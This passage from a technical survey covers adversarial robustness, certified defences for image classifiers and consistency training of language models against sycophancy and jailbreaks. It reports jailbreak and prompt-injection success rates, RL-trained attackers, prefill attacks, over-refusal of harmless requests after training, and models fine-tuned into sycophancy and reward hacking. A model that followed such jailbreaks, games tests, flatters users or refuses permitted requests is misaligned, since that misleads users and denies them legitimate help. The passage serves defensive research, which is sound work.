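| ViT-B/2, diffusion features matched | 50 million | 72.03% | 73.68% |

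*CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, from Huang and colleagues.*

At first, more generated data helps against both attacks. Then moving from 20 to 50 million images and from a 28-layer to a 70-layer network raises accuracy on the trained attack by 3.4 points and lowers it on the other by 0.5. The loss is small enough to be due to chance, but the gain clearly did not carry over to the other attack. The network and the data changed together, so we can't tell from the table which was responsible. The data alone probably wasn't, because the vision transformer trained with 50 million images does well on both attacks.

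The ImageNet comparison is cleaner because Huang and colleagues kept the network fixed. Four million generated images made a ViT-B/16 more robust to the ℓ∞ attack used in training, but lowered its accuracy under an ℓ2 attack from 53.3% to 50.8%. The other network, ConvNeXt-B, gained several points of accuracy under both attacks.

Changing the loss can also improve results on the attack used in training while worsening them on another. Adding the modified KL loss of Cui and colleagues to the 20-million-image set-up on CIFAR-10 gained 0.4 points on the training attack but lost 0.6 on the ℓ2 attack. Matching diffusion features raised both figures in every comparison, which is a better argument for that method than its small gains on the usual benchmark.

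### From attacks to proof

A model that survives every attack tried may still fail against a stronger one. Certification proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction, so certified accuracy is a lower limit on true robust accuracy. For one MNIST network in the comparison by Croce and Hein, certified accuracy is 93.32% and accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two.

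Exact proofs of this kind are hard for large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids the difficulty by changing the classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class gets a share p of the votes, and p is more than a half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

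$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p.

The formula comes from a flat boundary between two classes, which the proof shows is the worst case. If noisy copies of the image fall on the correct side with probability p, the image must be $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations of the noise from the boundary. An attacker who moves the image straight toward the boundary ties the vote after exactly that distance. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32.

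The share p has to be estimated. Carmon and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to pick the winning class and another 10,000 to find a lower limit on p, with at most a 0.1% chance of setting the limit too high. The certificate is therefore a proof with at most that chance of being wrong, and it applies to the majority vote, not to the network on its own.

To compare this with ℓ∞ results, one needs the ℓ2 length of the largest allowed change. If an attacker changes each of the 3,072 values by at most 2/255, the length is at most

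$$\frac{2}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.00784 \times 55.4 \approx 0.435$$

An ℓ2 certificate with a radius of 0.435 also covers every ℓ∞ attack at 2/255. With σ = 0.25, the predicted class needs about 96% of the votes to reach that radius.

The same conversion fails at the usual budget of 8/255, which needs a radius of 1.74. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit on p is only 0.9993 and the radius is 0.80, enough for about 3.7/255. More noise would extend the radius but make the images harder to recognise.

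### Stability training

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so it wins few votes. Stability training prepares it for the noise with

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{N}(x,\, \sigma^2 I)}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x') \big)$$

This is the TRADES loss with random noise in place of the attack. Its second term is again a consistency loss that needs no label, and it takes much less computation because there is no search for the worst x′. With σ = 0.25, the noise moves a typical colour value by about 64 levels, compared with 2 for the attack it protects against.

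Carmon and colleagues used stability training in the last step of robust self-training, with the same 500,000 pseudo-labelled web images as before.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Stability training, 50,000 labelled images | 77.9% | 58.6% |
| The same + 500,000 pseudo-labelled | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| Earlier ℓ∞ certification method, one network | 68.3% | 53.9% |
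| The same method, several networks combined | 64.1% | 63.6% |

*CIFAR-10, from Carmon and colleagues.*

Better settings had already put the baseline in the first row well ahead of earlier work on smoothing. The model trained with unlabelled images uses the same network and settings as that baseline, so its further 5.2-point gain comes from the unlabelled images. About half of that gain comes from better classification and the rest from greater stability, as the share of correct answers that came with a certificate rose from 75% to 79%.

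Labels mattered about as little for certified accuracy as they did for accuracy under attack. With 8,000 labels, certified accuracy exceeded that of the baseline trained on all 50,000. On SVHN, replacing the pseudo-labels of the extra images with true labels added at most one point. These results are important for the case for unlabelled data because the certificate doesn't depend on an attack, so gradient masking can't explain them.

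The guarantee comes with lower robust accuracy, though. Huang and colleagues measured 78.6% robust accuracy at 2/255 under AutoAttack for a model with ordinary adversarial training and no extra images. That is 15 points above the best certified figure in the table, although the two figures come from different networks, and AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy while certification gives a lower bound.

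### One pass instead of thousands

Randomised smoothing has to run the network thousands of times to certify an image and many times just to classify it. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Adversarial Boot Camp*, tried to train a single network whose ordinary output already equals the average over noise. They start from an accurate classifier f, discard the labels, and train a new network g to minimise

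$$\tfrac{1}{2} \big\| \mathrm{softmax}(g(x)) - \mathrm{softmax}(f(x)) \big\|^2 + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2} \big\| \nabla_x g(x) \big\|^2$$

The first term trains the new network to match the old one's outputs, as in distillation, and the second penalises steep slopes. The idea comes from physics. Averaging a function over Gaussian noise has the same effect as letting its values spread out like heat for a fixed time, and minimising this loss approximates one step of that spreading.

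On ImageNet, one pass over the training images was enough for certified accuracy comparable to that of randomised smoothing. The new network classified an image about eight times as fast on a GPU, and its top-5 accuracy (the true class is among the five most likely) was 86.1%, against 85.3% for the smoothed model. Retraining an adversarially trained network in the same way raised its median certified radius from 0.08 to 0.42. But on CIFAR-10, the method took five rounds of 200 epochs, five times as long as training the original classifier, which had used labels.

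The certificate is also weaker than it sounds. The theorems apply to an exact Gaussian average, and Campbell and colleagues don't limit how far their network may be from one. They still computed the radii by sampling noise around each image, which certifies the network's majority vote over the noisy copies. That guarantee covers the answer from a single pass only if the network behaves like its own average.

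The attack results only partly support the method. Under PGD, the median ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the network was 2.76, compared with 1.03 for an undefended network. Under DDN, an attack designed to find small perturbations, the figures were 1.07 and 0.86, so most of the apparent advantage disappeared. The smoothed model did somewhat better, at 1.21.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

The smoothing theorem applies to any classifier, so one can also leave the classifier unchanged and remove the noise from the image before classifying it. Diffusion models learn to remove noise, and the unconditional ones need no labels. In this approach, which Nicholas Carlini and others introduced in 2023, the program adds Gaussian noise to an image, a diffusion model removes it, an ordinary classifier names the class, and the usual vote follows. Neither network needs training against attacks. The classifier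 still learned from labels, as in robust self-training, but the stability comes entirely from the diffusion model, which can be trained without them.

The disadvantage is that each prediction takes more computation, since every vote now also requires a pass through a diffusion model. A related method uses a class-conditional diffusion model as the classifier itself. It adds noise to the image, removes it once for every possible class, and picks the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original. Researchers have also combined this method with randomised smoothing, but the computation grows with the number of classes, which makes a full test on ImageNet's 1,000 classes impractical.

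Huang and colleagues (2026) cite certified defences up to 2025 and find that they often either need a lot of computation to run or do worse under attack than adversarially trained models. The gap is widest for models trained on generated images. The vision transformer in the last row of their CIFAR-10 table keeps 91.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. It needs only a single pass per image, but it has no guarantee of robustness.

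## Applying the same idea to language models

Extra text in a prompt can change a language model's answer, much as a perturbation can change an image classifier's. A model that correctly answers "4" to a sum may answer "5" if the user mentions that an expert prefers 5. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, for example as fiction, so that a model complies when it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the model already responds well to the plain prompt, without the misleading text. Consistency training uses that response as the training target for the same request wrapped in misleading text, so no person has to write the target.

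### Matching answers or activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of doing this. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and others had developed against sycophancy, resembles self-training with fixed pseudo-labels:

1. Give the current model each plain prompt and record its answer.
2. Wrap the same request in misleading text.
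3. Fine-tune the model for one pass, with cross-entropy loss, to give the recorded answer to the wrapped prompt.

Activation consistency training (ACT) instead matches the network's internal activity before the answer begins. Let $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ be the list of numbers that a model with weights θ computes for prompt p at layer l and token t (a token is a word or part of one). The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l} \left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{plain}}) \right\|^2$$

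where θ₀ is the set of weights before training. The target is therefore frozen, as in FARE's loss for CLIP. ACT compares only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because matching at every position made training unstable.

A test without any training suggested this could work. Irpan and colleagues copied the activations for the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. Copying at a single layer gave 65%, so ACT matches activations at all layers.

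For sycophancy, the training data were multiple-choice questions in which the user favours a wrong option. The test used MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. For jailbreaks, the group disguised harmful requests in several ways and kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

### Results on Gemma and Gemini

| Model | Untrained | ACT | BCT |
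|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

*Share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion / accuracy on plain MMLU questions, in percent, from Irpan and colleagues.*

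Both methods made the Gemma models 10 to 15 points better at resisting wrong suggestions. Accuracy on plain questions changed by at most 2.5 points. As with images, matching outputs mostly affects stability and does little for correctness.

The two methods differed more on jailbreaks.

| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jailbreak success, ClearHarm | Jailbreak success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
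|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

*From Irpan and colleagues.*

BCT stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.9% to 26.9% on WildJailbreak and from 10.5% to 22.1% on XSTest. Each set has only about 100 prompts, and all were chosen because they look harmful, so ordinary users would see a smaller increase. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT cut jailbreak success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%, with no change on XSTest and a drop of about 8 points on WildJailbreak.

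This side effect is unsurprising because every target in the jailbreak set is a refusal. A model that refused everything would do very well on it, just as a constant classifier minimises a consistency loss on images. Irpan and colleagues left out harmless requests to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect adding some would reduce the problem.

### Why the current model supplies the targets

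Reusing answers saved from an older model would be easier, but they can become outdated. The developer may have changed its rules about what to refuse, or the older model may be worse.

The evidence on the second problem is mixed. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on fresh answers, its accuracy was 89.1%. In the jailbreak experiment, the saved answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is only one generation older. The resulting model stopped fewer jailbreaks than the model trained with BCT, but answered more harmless requests. Stale answers probably do serious damage only when the older model is far less capable.

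### Attackers trained on the defended model

Fixed jailbreaks are a weak test of a language model for the same reason that a few steps of PGD are a weak test of an image classifier. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) therefore trained a separate attacker against each defended model. Each attacker was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to get harmful answers. They counted the defense as broken on a request if any of 40 attempts succeeded.

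The defended models were reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Each trained on about 100 pairs of harmful requests, each pair with a plain and a disguised version, and 100 harmless prompts. The two versions shared no wording at the end, so ACT matched only about six tokens, mostly the formatting that ends the user's turn and opens the model's.

| Model | Fixed jailbreaks: none / ACT / BCT | Trained attacker: none / ACT / BCT |
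|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 / 4.5 / 0.0 | 94 / 1 / 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 / 0.0 / 18.4 | 100 / 0 / 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 / 2.4 / 51.0 | 100 / 14 / 36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 / 11.2 / 14.3 | 88 / 33 / 57 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 1.0 / 0.0 | 97 / 0 / 15 |

*Jailbreak success in percent, without a defence and with each method, from Shah and colleagues.*

Here ACT beat BCT, the reverse of the result on Gemini. One reason may be that ACT takes effect before the chain of thought begins, while BCT has to learn an entire safe one. When Shah and colleagues replaced the defended model's reasoning with compliant reasoning from the undefended one, ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, and most BCT models complied. But ACT lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with at most 2.4 points for BCT.

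The zeros in the table are probably optimistic. On Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, the trained attacker broke 36% of requests in 40 attempts each, while the fixed jailbreaks had succeeded 51% of the time with one prompt each, so the trained attacker was missing some weaknesses. It used no gradients, so gradient masking can't have hindered it, but Shah and colleagues did not test the stronger attacks available to someone who has the model's weights.

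Both defences did much worse against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model is supposed to process. Neither ACT nor BCT let through more than 4% of fixed injections on Qwen3-8B, but a trained attacker with eight attempts succeeded on 59% of examples against ACT and 94% against BCT. Across the five models, the attacker's success rate against ACT ranged from 37% to 96%.

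### Training on the model's own replies

BCT trains a model on good replies from their first word. In use, the model continues from whatever it has already written, including a bad start that it never saw in training. On-policy consistency training (OPCT), from Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, has the current model write its own reply to the wrapped prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, given the plain prompt, then scores each token $y_t$ of that reply:

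$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{wrapped}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{plain})$$

Suppose the reply to a disguised harmful request opens with "Sure", which has probability 0.6 under the current model and 0.01 under the frozen copy. Then δ is 4.1, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the reply opens with "Sorry", with probabilities 0.3 and 0.9, δ is −1.1 and training makes "Sorry" more likely. Averaged over many replies, δ is the KL divergence with the perturbed output first, while BCT's cross-entropy corresponds to putting the clean output first.

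OPCT reduced sycophancy more than BCT in all three models tested. Before training, a user's wrong suggestion raised the share of answers that matched it by an average of 9.7 percentage points. The increase was 5.5 points after BCT and 2.4 after OPCT. For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues used a similar trained attacker and also measured the models' ordinary ability.

| Model and training | Jailbreak success | Science questions (GPQA) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
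|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| with BCT | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| with OPCT | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| with BCT | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| with OPCT | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, none | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| with BCT | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| with OPCT | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

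*From the results tables of Han and colleagues; their abstract and introduction give different figures for BCT under attack.*

BCT's perfect defence of gpt-oss-20b is of little use because the model could no longer do mathematics. Han and colleagues also report that it refused many more harmless requests. When Shah and colleagues applied BCT to the same model with 100 harmless prompts added, it lost only 2.4 points on MMLU, so a lack of harmless examples probably contributed to the damage in Han and colleagues' experiment.

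OPCT avoided that collapse, but Qwen3-8B still lost 19 points on the science questions and 22 on mathematics, so "minimal capability degradation" understates the loss. OPCT also took about 16 hours for the three jailbreak runs, compared with 0.3 hours for BCT.

### Attention and intermediate layers

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied consistency training to two other parts of the network. Attention consistency training (AttCT) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) uses cosine similarity to compare activations inside the feed-forward blocks between the attention layers.

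On one sycophancy test, averaged over five models, users' suggestions had 1.9% of their original effect after AttCT and 19% after MLPCT. Both methods did better than BCT. On jailbreaks, AttCT improved results the most, but not clearly more than ACT.

Matching internal activity doesn't protect against attackers who write the first words of the model's reply themselves. These models process text from left to right, so the added words can't change the activations on the request before them, and the loss has nothing to correct. BCT, which trains on the reply, eliminated this attack in the group's tests. It also nearly eliminated the distressed-sounding replies that Gemma 3 27B writes when a user repeatedly rejects its answers, while all three methods that match internal activity made them more common.

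Training a model against one problem can reduce or worsen another. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT on jailbreaks removed 58% of the effect of users' suggestions. BCT against distressed replies raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87%, perhaps because the model had learned to keep helping under pressure. BCT on jailbreaks left jailbreak success on ClearHarm at 51%, although Irpan and colleagues had cut it to 11.0% with the same method and model. The training data and settings differed, so knowing that a model was trained with BCT isn't enough to predict how well the training will work.

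### Fixed prompts and useful hints

BCT and ACT wrap each prompt in advance and, unlike adversarial training for images, don't search for a worse wrapping. OPCT generates new replies during training, but its wrapped prompts are also fixed. Training on fixed prompts may be why trained attackers often do much better than fixed attacks.

Attacks on language models also have no counterpart to ε. An attacker can add a sentence or a page, or rewrite the whole request. Without a limit on the change, there is no defined neighbourhood to search for the worst case or to certify, so a test result applies only to the kinds of wrapping and attacker tested.

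A more basic difference is that a picture of a dog still shows a dog after a change of 8 brightness levels, but text added to a question can change the right answer or help the model find it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested this with hints such as "I believe the answer is B" in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026). They trained two small models with BCT, ACT, AttCT and rate matching. Rate matching uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the hinted option about as often as it would without the hint.

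Before training, the models followed both correct and incorrect hints more than half the time on questions they got wrong without a hint. Every training method reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of incorrect ones. This follows from the loss, which is lowest when the model ignores all hints. Ignoring them was also reasonable on this training data, where only 239 of 1,213 hints were correct, no better than guessing among four options, but real users are presumably right more often.

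Other remedies for sycophancy have the same problem. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating? (2026)* tried special instructions and direct changes to a model's activations, and found that interventions that made models resist wrong suggestions tended to make them resist right ones too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating (2026)* reports that suppressing sycophancy often also makes models less likely to revise an answer when the user supplies real evidence.

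The protection also depends on where the hint appears. Gupta and colleagues put every training hint before the question. For hints that were equally persuasive before training, ACT reduced how often a Llama model followed wrong ones by 82% when they came before the answer options, but by only 17% when they came after. The attention heads that carried hints to the answer were also still in use after training. Resetting those heads to their state without a hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

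### When the plain answer is wrong

The training targets also include the model's mistakes on plain prompts. Gemma 2 2B got 39% of plain MMLU questions wrong before BCT and 38% afterwards. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues avoided teaching unsafe answers by keeping only requests that the model already refused. The method therefore still depends on human judgement in the choice of requests, the wrappings and the filter, and in the earlier safety training that taught the model to refuse.

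In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested models without that safeguard. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave, then applied consistency training.

| Behaviour trained in beforehand | Change with ACT | Change with BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |
| Reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training) | −17.2 | −17.5 |

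*Average change in the rate of bad behaviour, in percentage points, over 20 runs each, from Africa and Mani.*

ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT reduced it in 7 of 20, which suggests harm but could be due to chance. Africa and Mani explain that these models were already sycophantic, so their answers to plain prompts were often sycophantic too. That explanation is incomplete, because the plain prompt in their example is an arithmetic question with no user opinion to agree with.

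Bad behaviour that is present before training does not always persist either, as the large drop in reward hacking shows. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces stable habits, such as agreeing with the user, and weakens behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt. Instruction-tuned models were less at risk. Across the methods compared on Llama models, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in the base versions but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned ones.

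Consistency training also affected behaviour it did not target. The average score on StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.
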